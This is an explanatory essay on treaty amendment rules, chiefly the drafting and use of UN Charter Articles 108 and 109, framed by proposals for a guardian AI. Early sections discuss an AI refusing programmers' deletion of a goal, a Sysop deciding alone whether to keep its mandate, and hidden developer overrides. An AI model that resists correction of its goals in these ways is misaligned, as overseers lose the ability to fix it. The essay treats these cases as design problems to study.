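# How the UN Charter, the IAEA Statute and the Montreal Protocol are amended, and what a guardian AI charter could borrow

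## What a guardian AI charter is, and how treaties change

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited protective mandate, such as preventing catastrophes, and no general power to rule. Its charter sets out the mandate and its limits, either for the system or for a global authority that directs it. Nobody has built such a system and no state has signed such a charter, but writers on AI have sketched versions of the idea since at least 2001. Any charter that lasts will need a rule for amending it, because its drafters will only partly understand the technology.

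Drafters of international treaties have faced the same need for 80 years and met it in very different ways. Three treaties show the range: the Charter of the United Nations (1945); the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (1956), which set up the body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities; and the Montreal Protocol (1987), under which states phase out substances that destroy the ozone layer.

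### Two early proposals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called his version an "AI Nanny". Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, considered a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would either hold off the Singularity for ever or delay it until humanity knew how to bring it about safely. (The Singularity, in this literature, is the upheaval that would follow once machines far outstrip human intelligence.) A year earlier Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had listed the goals that programmers would give the system. Some of them reach well beyond protection, such as helping to abolish disease and scarcity. Four bear on how the system could change:

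- a strong inhibition against altering its own preprogrammed goals;
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand;
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

The last of these would let people persuade the system that it had misunderstood an instruction, but the list contains no way to tell it that the instruction was wrong. Goertzel considered the objection that the programmers might notice a mistake and want to adjust the goals, only for the system to refuse. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, conceded that the system might misread even its duty of open-mindedness, and advised people to get a feel for the system before giving it much power. He answered only "Oops"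 to another imagined critic, who asked what happens if someone finds a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody can undo it.

The AI Nanny has an expiry date instead of an amendment rule. Goertzel admitted that its 200-year term was arbitrary. If researchers learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, humanity would wait out the other 180. If they still didn't know how after 200 years, people could launch the system again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control.

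Goertzel defended the scheme partly by arguing that a nanny would be far easier to build than an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. If they are right, programmers are no more likely to get the nanny's goals right on the first attempt than the other AI's, and the lack of a way to correct them matters more.

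Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had described a larger idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A "Sysop", or system operator, would be a single superintelligence acting as the operating system of the whole solar system. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail, as an illegal operation fails on a computer. Yudkowsky expected that if many AIs each governed their own territory instead, one would sooner or later attack the others. If defences turned out to be perfect, a ruling class could torture its subjects and nobody outside could intervene.

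The system would take on the role of Sysop only if it concluded that doing so served Friendliness, Yudkowsky's word for benefiting humans and not harming them. Programmers would not write the role into it. Jim Fehlinger, a correspondent on a mailing list, asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over time and needed correcting. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that under pressure great enough to break the arrangement, the system would reject the role and continue as a Friendly superintelligence without it. Under this design, the system itself would decide when to change its mandate.

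The goals underneath the role are harder to correct. In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain that all three are right. Its programmers want to delete G3. If the AI refuses, its later self will pursue all three goals, but if it permits the deletion, its later self will pursue only G1 and G2. Refusing better satisfies its present goals, so it refuses. Any system that treats its goals as correct by definition has a motive to resist changes to them, even without malice or a love of power, and Goertzel's added inhibition would only strengthen that motive.

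Yudkowsky's remedy, which he named "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about what Friendliness is. Because the programmers know something about Friendliness, the AI would count their corrections as evidence and have its own reason to accept them. He warned that if designers merely attach probabilities to the goals, the system may come to treat the goals as stand-ins for whatever signal adjusts them, and pursue that signal.

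All this was only a design on paper, and its author has since moved on. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes how he went from proposing the Sysop to urging a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it is a personal blog post and therefore weak evidence.

### Two meanings of "charter"

Neither proposal contains a procedure for states or the public to amend the goals. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, made the related complaint that the Singularity Institute's analysis left out the political process. Yudkowsky (2003) quoted the complaint in order to answer it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

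The complaint points to an ambiguity in the word "charter". It may mean an agreement among states that sets up an authority, gives it powers and says who controls it, or it may mean the goals and prohibitions built into the AI system itself. Either can exist without the other. Goertzel accepted that his AI nanny would need a world government only "sort of", since one party might install it without asking anyone. In that case there would be instructions but no agreement. States could also create an authority over AI development that never builds a guardian.

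Where a guardian AI has both a treaty and built-in goals, amending one does not amend the other. If states voted for a narrower mandate and ratified it, engineers would still have to change the machine. If the machine reasons like the one with three goals, it will resist the change. The machine could also be changed without any vote. Goertzel discussed the fear that developers might hide an override that made the nanny obey only them. He replied that they would have reason not to, because others who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely. His reply rests on a hope about how the builders will behave, and no treaty clause enforces that behavior.

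Treaty law deals with the first meaning, the agreement among states.

### The default rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for treaties. It entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. Articles 39 to 41 cover amendment. Under Article 39, the parties to a treaty may amend it by agreement. Article 40 supplies rules for multilateral treaties that have none of their own. Its central rule is that an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it.

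Suppose states A, B and C have a treaty that caps the computing power used to train any AI model at 100 units. A and B later agree to lower the cap to 50, but C declines. The cap is now 50 between A and B, but it remains 100 between C and either of them, because the original treaty is the one they share. If D joins afterwards without declaring a different intention, it is bound by the new version with A and B and by the old version with C. Both versions are then in force, possibly for decades.

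Article 41 covers a narrower case, in which some of the parties change the treaty among themselves without proposing the change to everyone. They may do so if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty does not address such changes, they may make one only if it does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or concern a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. They must notify the other parties, unless the treaty provides for the change and sets a different rule on notice.

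Parallel versions of a treaty are tolerable when it consists of promises that each state owes to each of the others, but they do not work for anything the parties hold in common. A council cannot have ten seats for some members and twelve for the rest, and a single guardian AI could hardly act under two mandates, depending on whose territory a threat came from. Drafters of treaties that create institutions therefore use the exception that opens Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and write a rule that binds every party. Article 5 applies the Convention to the founding treaties of international organisations but leaves each organisation's own rules intact.

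Article 4 of the Convention limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, so it does not apply directly to the UN Charter or the IAEA Statute. Any of its rules that bind states independently of the Convention still apply to both. The Montreal Protocol was concluded in 1987, seven years after the Convention entered into force, so the Convention can apply to it. All three treaties have their own amendment clauses, so the default matters mainly as the baseline their drafters departed from.

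### From proposal to entry into force

An amendment normally passes through four stages, starting with the proposal. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every party must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in deciding how to respond to it and in negotiating the text.

Adoption comes next and fixes the wording. By default, it requires the consent of all the states that helped draw up the text. At an international conference, it requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state to the new text, and a government may vote for an amendment that it never accepts.

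Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound, and it gives "acceptance" and "approval" the same definition. A state's constitution often requires a vote of parliament first, and many amendments stall at this stage. The government then normally deposits a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a text subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the text's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

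The last stage is entry into force, when the new text becomes binding. The text usually sets the condition for this, such as a certain number of ratifications. If it doesn't, the Vienna Convention requires consent from every state that negotiated the text, which gives each of them a veto.

Amendment rules differ in who may propose a change, who must agree to the wording, who must ratify it, and who is bound at the end. Under the default rules, all parties take part in deciding how to handle a proposal, the negotiating states or two-thirds of a conference agree on the text, each state decides for itself whether to ratify, and only those that ratify are bound. Under the UN Charter, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The IAEA Statute also has a two-thirds rule but doesn't require any particular state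 to ratify. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change some of its controls without any ratification.

### Two ways for an amendment rule to fail

A rule can block a change that the charter needs or allow a harmful one. Goertzel's "Oops" is a pure example of the first error, and the hidden override is a version of the second. The need for change can arise quickly. Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of Friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, only three years after publishing the first one. He joked that the new text would hold until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that the insight had taken two days.

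Raising the number of votes required makes harmful changes less likely to pass, but also makes needed changes more likely to fail. In a hypothetical charter with nine member states, suppose each state independently judges any proposal correctly four times in five. If the rule requires *k* votes, the probability that a needed change passes is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to 9, of C(9, *j*) × 0.8^*j* × 0.2^(9−*j*), where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* states out of nine. For a harmful change, the formula is the same with 0.8 and 0.2 swapped.

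| Votes required | Chance that a needed change fails | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 26.2% | 0.03% |
| 8 of 9 | 56.4% | 0.002% |
| 9 of 9 | 86.6% | 0.00005% |

Each increase in the number of votes required is much harder to justify than the last. Going from five votes to six raises the chance of rejecting a needed amendment by 6.6 percentage points and lowers the chance of passing a harmful one by 1.7. If needed and harmful proposals come up equally often, that is worthwhile only if a harmful amendment does more than four times as much damage as a missed one. Going from eight votes to unanimity is worthwhile only if it does more than about 16,000 times as much.

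Someone who believes that one bad amendment to a superintelligent system could end in extinction might accept even that ratio. But failing to make a needed correction to the same system could be just as bad. The ratio then falls back towards one, and a simple majority is the better rule by this calculation.

Real states do not judge independently, and they vote according to their interests as well as their judgement. If one of the nine profits from the existing text and always votes to keep it, a unanimity rule blocks every needed change. A harmful change passes under any voting threshold if all nine rely on the same mistaken report.

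## How the UN Charter's amendment rule was agreed in 1945

The UN Charter's amendment rule gives a special role to the five permanent members of the Security Council, the body with primary responsibility for peace and security. The Council also has ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Every member state has one vote in the Assembly.

### Articles 108 and 109

The current wording, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, gives two ways to amend the Charter. Under Article 108, the General Assembly adopts an amendment by a vote of two-thirds of its members, so 129 of the 193 must vote in favour. Because the Charter counts all members here, not just votes cast, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If only 150 states vote, 86% of them must vote in favour to reach 129. The Assembly's other important decisions need two-thirds of the members present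 and voting, which would be 100 of the 150.

At least 129 members must then also ratify the amendment, including the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and at least 124 of the other 188. They need not be the states that voted for it. Once enough members have ratified the amendment, it comes into force for every member, including up to 64 of those 188 that have not ratified it.

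Article 109 provides for a General Conference to review the Charter. Calling the conference requires 129 votes in the General Assembly and the votes of any nine members of the Security Council. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can only recommend changes and needs a two-thirds vote to do so. Those changes then need the same ratifications as an amendment under Article 108.

| Step | Votes or ratifications needed today | Can one permanent member stop it alone? |
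|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts an amendment (Article 108) | 129 of 193 | No |
| States ratify it (Article 108) | 129 of 193, including all five permanent members | Yes |
| Assembly and Council call a review conference (Article 109, paragraph 1) | 129 of 193, and any 9 of 15 on the Council | No |
| Conference recommends a change (Article 109, paragraph 2) | Two-thirds, or 129 if every member votes | No |
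| States ratify the change (Article 109, paragraph 2) | 129 of 193, including all five permanent members | Yes |

The rule for calling a conference requires the votes of any nine Security Council members, so nine of the ten elected members would be enough, even if all five permanent members voted against. By contrast, the Council's ordinary rule on questions of substance requires all five permanent members to agree. In 1945 the Council had eleven members, six of them elected, and the Charter required the votes of any seven, so at least one permanent member had to agree to a conference.

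A permanent member that opposes an amendment therefore has one vote among 193 in the Assembly and one at a review conference. It can veto the amendment only at the ratification stage, by not ratifying. Shahr-yar Sharei, who directs a Brussels research centre on the Charter, points out in Democracy Without Borders' *United Nations charter reform and the unfulfilled promise of San Francisco* that the Charter sets no clear time limit for ratifying. It also has no rule for when a permanent member neither accepts nor rejects an amendment, so as the text stands, the amendment stays pending.

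The third paragraph of Article 109 made a special rule for the Assembly's tenth annual session, which fell in 1955. If no review conference had met before then, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda automatically, and a majority of the Assembly's members and any seven members of the Council could call it. With the fifty states that took part in drafting the Charter, that meant 26 Assembly votes instead of the 34 needed under the ordinary rule. The ordinary rule also required seven Council votes, so the only concessions were the lower Assembly threshold and the guaranteed place on the agenda. States later enlarged the Council to fifteen and raised the ordinary requirement from seven Council votes to nine. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* confirms that they changed only the first paragraph of the article, so the third paragraph still requires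 seven.

### What the sponsors proposed

The great powers alone wrote the first draft. American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington from 21 August to 28 September 1944, and Chinese officials then met the Americans and the British there until 7 October. Their proposals, reprinted in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, listed "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states" as their first principle, but gave the permanent members of the Security Council more power over amendments than other members. The Assembly would adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and it would bind all members once every permanent member and a majority of the others had ratified it.

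For a membership of fifty, this meant the five permanent members and 23 others, or 28 in all. The final Charter requires two-thirds, which would have been 34. The change gave smaller states as a group more protection against amendments they disliked and did not alter the position of the five.

A conference in San Francisco turned the proposals into a treaty between 25 April and 26 June 1945. The four sponsors arrived with an agreed text, and while there they added a joint amendment providing for a review conference. France consulted with them as the fifth permanent member. Many other delegations wanted more than the possibility of a review, and Canada proposed that the review conference meet within five to ten years.

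The five delegations discussed the Canadian proposal on 4 June. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945), a subcommittee had finished debating it and would vote at its next meeting. Edward Stettinius, the American Secretary of State, expected the five to lose. Lord Halifax, for Britain, was willing to accept changes that Hamilton Fish Armstrong, an adviser to the American delegation, had suggested at the previous meeting. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, would not depart from the joint text without new instructions. He said the five had lost votes before and had still stood by their position. Stettinius proposed asking the subcommittee to wait again while Moscow considered its reply.

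The great powers could not count on a majority at San Francisco, even on when to hold a conference. They had more control over ratification, because the Charter would have little effect without them.

### The bargain over a review conference

On 8 June the subcommittee on Charter amendment took up a Mexican proposal on how a review conference would vote and how its amendments would enter into force. Armstrong said the United States would not ratify the Charter if such a conference could change the major powers' responsibilities. Lester Pearson of Canada asked the subcommittee not to vote yet.

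The American delegates met the next morning to decide what to offer. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) are informal notes taken by one side, but they record what the delegates said in private. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's chief planner for the new organisation, insisted that the United States could not join without the power to control amendments. When Armstrong reported that Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, had seemed surprised to hear this, Pasvolsky replied that Evatt had heard it several times.

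Armstrong expected the opposition to centre on the review conference. The smaller states wanted the conference to set its own rules of procedure, including the method of ratification. If they had succeeded, a two-thirds majority there might have declared that amendments no longer needed the consent of the five permanent members, and the states without a veto could then have abolished it. Pasvolsky said the United States would have to oppose the idea.

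Harold Stassen, a naval officer and former governor of Minnesota, complained of an "insurrection" by Australia and Belgium. Their representatives had been telling others in cloakrooms that the Charter was inadequate and that their governments could not join unless it included a proper provision for revising it. Stassen had told them to leave San Francisco if they could not accept the Charter, and not to spoil it for everyone else.

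He also had an offer to make. Early in the meeting he opposed fixing any date for a review, on the ground that the demand came from states that thought the Charter inadequate. By the end he had put forward a package of four points:

- a provision allowing members to withdraw;
- provisions for suspending and expelling members;
- no retreat from the veto over ratification;
- a place on the Assembly's agenda, in the Charter's tenth year, for the question of calling a review conference.

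Stassen's last point guaranteed the smaller states a debate on whether to hold a review conference, but not the conference itself. It became the third paragraph of Article 109, with the lower voting threshold added. The veto and the provisions on suspension and expulsion went into the Charter unchanged, and only the withdrawal clause was dropped.

The delegation planned to lobby hard for the package. Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with Latin America, offered to press the smaller countries over the weekend if he knew which points they should give up. John Hickerson of the State Department suggested he stress that the United States could not join without a veto over amendments.

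Sharei, writing for Democracy Without Borders, agrees with these minutes that American representatives used the prospect of later reform to calm the critics. But Sharei overstates the text in describing the Charter as scheduling a review conference for 1955 at the latest. Paragraph 3 required the Assembly only to consider the proposal for a conference, which would be held "if so decided". Delegates may well have left expecting a conference, but the drafters did not promise one, and none has been held.

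The prospect still mattered to governments deciding whether to join. Armstrong told his colleagues that a Norwegian delegate had asked him what a small state would gain from membership. Pasvolsky listed a seat at any convention to revise the Charter among the benefits. He did not suggest that the convention could bring a revision into force by itself.

### Leaving instead of accepting

A rule that binds states to amendments they have rejected raises the question of whether they may leave. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) had let any state leave on two years' notice if it had met its obligations. Under Article 26, a member that dissented from an amendment was not bound by it but ceased to be a member. Amendments took effect once every state on the League's Council and a majority of the states in its Assembly had ratified them, so any Council member, including one elected for a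 short term, could block an amendment.

The UN's drafters narrowed the veto over amendments to five named states and raised the number of ratifications required, but amendments bind even the states that reject them, and the Charter does not mention withdrawal. The drafters at San Francisco left withdrawal out deliberately, and the omission was unpopular. Several Latin American governments wanted a right to leave. Rockefeller said that Ecuador had changed its position on withdrawal because the major powers insisted on their veto over amendments. Britain wanted a sentence confirming that a state could leave if it could not accept an amendment, and the Soviet Union wanted the Charter itself to cover withdrawal.

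Most of the Americans who spoke on 9 June had come to favour a general withdrawal clause. Senator Tom Connally argued that nobody could force a state to do what it did not want to do, and that a statement in a committee's report would have no legal force. John Foster Dulles, a lawyer on the delegation, was content for the Charter not to mention withdrawal. He said that since the Charter did not forbid withdrawal, a state could leave unless the others were prepared to keep it in by force. Pasvolsky thought any withdrawal clause would weaken the organisation, and President Truman had already told the delegation not to support a general one.

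The conference settled on a declaration about withdrawal, kept in its records. Under the declaration, members' highest duty was to keep cooperating, but the organisation would not compel a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw. Two of the grounds for withdrawal concern amendments. A member may leave if an amendment changes its rights and duties without its agreement and it finds the change unacceptable. It may also leave if the Assembly or a review conference accepts an amendment by the necessary majority but the amendment then fails for lack of ratifications.

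The second ground for withdrawal applies when a permanent member blocks an amendment. If 150 states adopt and ratify an amendment and one permanent member refuses to ratify it, any of the 150 may leave the UN. Few would find this useful, since a small state that left would lose its vote and probably change nothing. A mass departure might persuade a permanent member to give way, but the states would have to organise it, and those with the most to lose from a weaker UN would have good reason to stay.

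The declaration also contains a sentence based on a draft by Henri Rolin, a Belgian senator, which Pasvolsky had called "a monstrosity". The sentence says that withdrawals would become inevitable if the organisation, "deceiving the hopes of humanity", could not keep the peace or did so only at the expense of law and justice.

### The arguments over the veto

Defenders of the veto over amendments argue that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it. The record supports this claim for the United States. Pasvolsky and Hickerson made the same point to their own colleagues, whom they had no reason to bluff, and Armstrong had made it to other governments the day before. The threat was also credible because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, two of the senators who would vote on the Charter, were at the meeting.

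The same minutes show the American delegates using the refusal as a tactic. Vandenberg thought opposition would end if the United States stated emphatically what it could not accept. Hickerson wanted to keep repeating the point until the delegation had a programme to offer. Australia and Belgium had also hinted that they might not join, yet all fifty states signed without reservations, according to *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations*. The smaller states never tested whether the United States would stand by its refusal. In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, James (2024) counts the permanent members' vetoes among the rules that only seem inevitable.

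These two meetings provide less evidence about the other four powers. On 4 June Gromyko defended the joint text against a fixed date for the conference, a smaller matter than ratification, and Halifax was ready to concede the date. Nobody at either meeting reported that Britain, China, France or the Soviet Union would stay out of the UN if it lost the veto over amendments.

The American objection was also narrower than the veto it produced. Armstrong warned of a conference that might change the responsibilities of the major powers, and a veto limited to amendments of that kind would have met his point. Article 108 gives the five permanent members a veto over every amendment, including one that concerns only the size of a committee on economic affairs. Armstrong's warning supports having some veto, but it doesn't show that the veto had to be this wide. The drafters may have had a practical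 reason for the wider veto, since states would quarrel over which amendments affected the major powers, and someone would have to decide.

Defenders also value the veto because it assured the permanent members that others could not enlarge their duties later. Those members were taking on the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and a government that accepts such a duty wants that assurance. This argument closely fits Armstrong's warning. But the other members were also taking on duties, including a duty to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 108 allows two-thirds of the membership to enlarge a member's duties without its consent, so the assurance these other members had was the right to leave.

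Pasvolsky explained why the right to withdraw was worth less than it had been under the League. A state that left the League escaped its authority, but the UN would also be able to act towards non-members, so a state that left might still be subject to the organisation without a voice in it. He thought this would make states less tempted to withdraw. It is also a reason to doubt that the right to withdraw compensated smaller states for the lack of a veto.

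Critics of the veto object that any amendment to remove or narrow a permanent member's privileges needs that member's ratification. The smaller states understood this in 1945, so they wanted a review conference to control the method of ratification. When the Assembly's legal committee discussed a possible review eight years later, even delegations that wanted changes recognised that every permanent member would have to approve them (United Nations, 1953).

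The objection is correct about existing privileges, but the five permanent members cannot use Article 108 to give themselves new ones unless 124 other states ratify. The rule therefore protects the 1945 balance from change in either direction, and how much this matters depends on how far the world has moved away from that balance.

As a rough estimate, if each state independently judges a proposal correctly four times in five, as assumed earlier for a charter with nine members, a needed amendment would almost certainly be ratified by the required 124 of the 188 members without a veto. The probability that all five permanent members would ratify it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it would fail about two times in three, almost always because a permanent member had not ratified it. Even if each of the five were right 95 times in 100, it would fail 23% of the time. A harmful amendment would have practically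 no chance of reaching two-thirds, so the veto would stop almost no harmful amendments that would otherwise pass.

These figures help separate two purposes that a veto might serve, though they are of little use in judging any particular amendment. A two-thirds rule among 193 states already guards strongly against errors of judgement, provided the errors are independent. The veto guards against a majority that knowingly seeks to change the terms at the expense of the five permanent members, the danger Armstrong described to the subcommittee.

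## The UN Charter's record: three rounds of amendment and a review conference never held

The General Assembly has adopted amendments to the UN Charter three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971. All of them enlarged a council or changed the number of votes a decision needs, and all came into force. In 1955 the Assembly also decided to hold the review conference that smaller states had sought at San Francisco. It left the date open, and 71 years later the conference has not met.

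### The decision of 1955

Nobody had called a review conference by the time the Assembly's tenth session opened in September 1955, so Article 109(3) automatically put the question on the agenda. The UN had 60 members, so the lower threshold for that session was 31 Assembly votes instead of the usual 40.

According to the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a confidential brief for the American delegation, no substantial number of states had strongly called for a review conference. Governments generally blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies more than on the Charter. They expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto. Poorer states wanted amendments on economic and colonial questions, but it was unlikely that all the other permanent members would ratify them.

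The United States still wanted the Assembly to decide in principle to hold a conference. It hoped for procedural agreements that needed no amendment, and for a few amendments that world opinion might push the Soviet Union to ratify. Officials thought that even a conference that changed nothing would show how flexible the Charter already was and which further commitments states would refuse. But 1956 was an election year, so the delegation was to oppose any conference before 1957 and otherwise keep the timing as open as possible.

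Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France were the most strongly opposed to deciding at that session to hold a conference. In mid-September British officials offered the Americans a compromise text, which survives in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*. The British text called a conference desirable "at an appropriate time" and gave a committee of eleven states until 1960 to recommend a date. Under the American counter-draft, the Assembly would decide that a conference "should be held", and a commission of 17 states would report within a year. The resolution that reached the Assembly combined the American decision to hold a conference with the British phrase "at an appropriate time".

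Iraq, one of the sponsors, had pressed for a review for five years. In the debate of 17 November (United Nations, 1955), the Iraqi delegate al-Jamali recalled that the delegates at San Francisco had written the Charter in wartime, without knowing what would follow. He said that many states had joined since and that he expected the membership to reach almost eighty soon. Most delegations in 1945 had opposed the veto, he said, and accepted it only because the alternative was no United Nations.

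The Danish delegate, Andersen, replied that conflicting interests caused the tension between states and that rewording a few articles would not remove it. He also saw no reason to hurry to call a conference while the lower threshold lasted, because a group of states too small to call one under the ordinary rule would also be too small to amend the Charter. His arithmetic was right, but a conference might have won over states that had seen no reason to call one.

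India objected to the resolution's promise of a conference. Krishna Menon had asked the sponsors to write that one "might" be held, which would have left later sessions free to hold none. The UN General Assembly's *547th plenary meeting* (1955) records his fear that a majority would one day declare the time appropriate when it was not. He said that time might come in six months, two years or 100 years.

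Prince Wan Waithayakon of Thailand wanted the Assembly to decide at once, because if the session passed without a decision, any later conference would need the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly. He therefore opposed a Syrian proposal to have a committee study whether a review was desirable, since that would use up the session. The Assembly rejected the Syrian amendments. Sir Pierson Dixon of Britain reassured the doubters that the preparatory committee would be free to report in 1957 that it was not yet time for a conference. The American delegate said his government would have much preferred a decision to hold an early conference, which seems inconsistent with its private wish to keep the date open.

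On 21 November 1955 the UN General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 992 (X), *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members*, by 43 votes to 6 with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Syria voted against it. Afghanistan, Denmark, Iceland, India, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Yemen and Yugoslavia abstained. France and South Africa, which had recently withdrawn their delegations over disputes about how to interpret the Charter, did not vote.

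The Security Council concurred on 16 December in *Resolution 110 (1955)*. Nine members voted in favour (Belgium, Brazil, China, Iran, New Zealand, Peru, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States), the Soviet Union voted against, and France abstained. The Soviet vote would normally have been a veto on a question of substance, but it did not block this decision because the Charter required only the votes of any seven members.

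The Soviet Union had also resisted by telling the Assembly that it would take no part in the preparatory committee, and Poland and Czechoslovakia had announced the same. A committee meant for every member would therefore start work without the permanent member most likely to refuse ratification.

The committee was to advise on the time, place and procedures of the conference. It first reported in June 1957, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957). That October a group of states including India submitted a draft resolution to the Assembly to keep the committee "in being". The committee reported again in 1959, and the Assembly passed another resolution on the subject that November. In September 1965 the committee sent the Assembly a two-page report, but it never proposed a date for the conference. Since 1975 the Assembly has referred proposals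 about the Charter to a different body, the Special Committee on the Charter.

### Whether the third paragraph still has force

The third paragraph of Article 109 remains in the Charter. If it still has legal force, 97 of today's 193 members and any seven members of the Security Council might be able to call a review conference. If it does not, calling one requires the votes of 129 members and any nine members of the Council.

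The 1955 decision to hold a conference arguably still stands. The General Assembly and the Security Council both approved it before the tenth session closed on 20 December 1955, each with more votes than it needed, and neither has revoked its approval. Under the resolution, a conference "shall be held". On this view, only the date is missing, and a majority of the Assembly can set it. Menon assumed as much in 1955 when he warned that a majority would judge whether the time was appropriate.

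However, the paragraph grants the lower threshold only for the tenth session. If a single vote in 1955 could preserve that threshold permanently, the Assembly turned a one-time exception into a standing rule without amending the Charter. The United Nations' note on the Charter's amendments also supports the narrower reading. It explains that states left the figure of seven Council votes in the third paragraph because the Assembly and the Council had already acted on that paragraph in 1955.

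The missing date is a further obstacle. Under the first paragraph of Article 109, the ordinary thresholds also apply to fixing a conference's date and place, and the third paragraph has no separate rule for this. The most natural reading is that the 1955 decision in principle still stands, but setting a date takes the ordinary vote of 129 states and nine Council members. The 1955 decision then has some moral weight but almost no legal use, because the same vote could call a new conference without it.

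The lower threshold made no difference at the time. Resolution 992 (X) had the support of 43 states, when the ordinary rule required 40, and the Council cast nine votes in favor, when the ordinary rule required seven. The same majorities could have fixed a date and place, but their governments did not agree on when to meet. A charter that relies on a later review therefore needs either a date or a rule for setting one when the parties cannot agree.

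If 97 states used the lower threshold today to call a conference over everyone else's objections, they would also be 32 votes short of the 129 needed to recommend a change, assuming every member voted.

### The amendments of 1963, 1965 and 1971

While the committee on a review conference kept reporting, states amended the Charter by the ordinary route in Article 108.

| Adopted by the Assembly | Change | In force | Time taken |
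|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | Security Council enlarged from 11 to 15 members, with 9 votes needed for a decision instead of 7; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 | 31 August 1965 | 20 months |
| 20 December 1965 | Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from 7 to 9 | 12 June 1968 | 30 months |
| 20 December 1971 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 members | 24 September 1973 | 21 months |

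The pressure for larger councils came from new members. An informal agreement of 1946 gave the elected seats on the Security Council to particular regions, with no obvious place for the Asian and African states that joined from 1955 onwards. Latin American states and Spain proposed an enlargement in 1956, partly because they feared losing their own seats. The Soviet Union tied enlargement to the question of which government should represent China, and wanted firm guarantees for its allies in Eastern Europe. The proposals then stalled for several years.

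In December 1963, when the UN had 113 members, the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Security Council. Among the permanent members, France and the Soviet Union voted against the amendments, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, according to *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan 2026). Only China, then represented by the government in Taipei, voted in favour. All five nevertheless ratified the amendments within two years, by the end of August 1965.

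A government's vote in the Assembly therefore does not reliably predict whether it will ratify an amendment. Ryan suggests that the permanent members reconsidered because of the influence of a membership transformed by decolonisation. He infers this without citing any government's stated reasons, but it fits the circumstances. The superpowers were competing for influence in Africa and Asia, and a permanent member that refused to ratify would have been alone in blocking the seats that dozens of new states wanted.

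The permanent members probably influenced one another in this case, whereas the rough estimate given earlier for a five-member veto assumed that each judged a proposal independently. Each government could see others ratifying, and refusal became more conspicuous for those that had not yet ratified. Under such pressure, all five are much more likely to accept a change than if each decided independently.

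The permanent members also gave up little in the enlargement. Each kept its veto, but defeating a resolution by withholding votes now took seven states instead of five. The United States, which could usually find enough friendly states to defeat a resolution that way, did not cast its first veto until 1970. Ryan says it is harder to ask powerful states to give up a privilege than to ask them to admit more members.

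The 1965 amendment fixed a gap left by the first round, which had enlarged the Council to fifteen members without changing the number of Council votes that Article 109 requires for a review conference. From August 1965 to June 1968, seven of the fifteen members, fewer than half, could therefore have approved one. Raising the number to nine restored the need for a majority, but not the need for at least one permanent member's vote. As a by-product of these amendments, which the permanent members themselves ratified, those members cannot block a conference even together. Campaigners now prize this feature of Article 109 most.

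The 1971 amendment doubled the membership of the Economic and Social Council, which gives no member a veto and mainly produces recommendations and reports. States have not amended the Charter since that change came into force in 1973.

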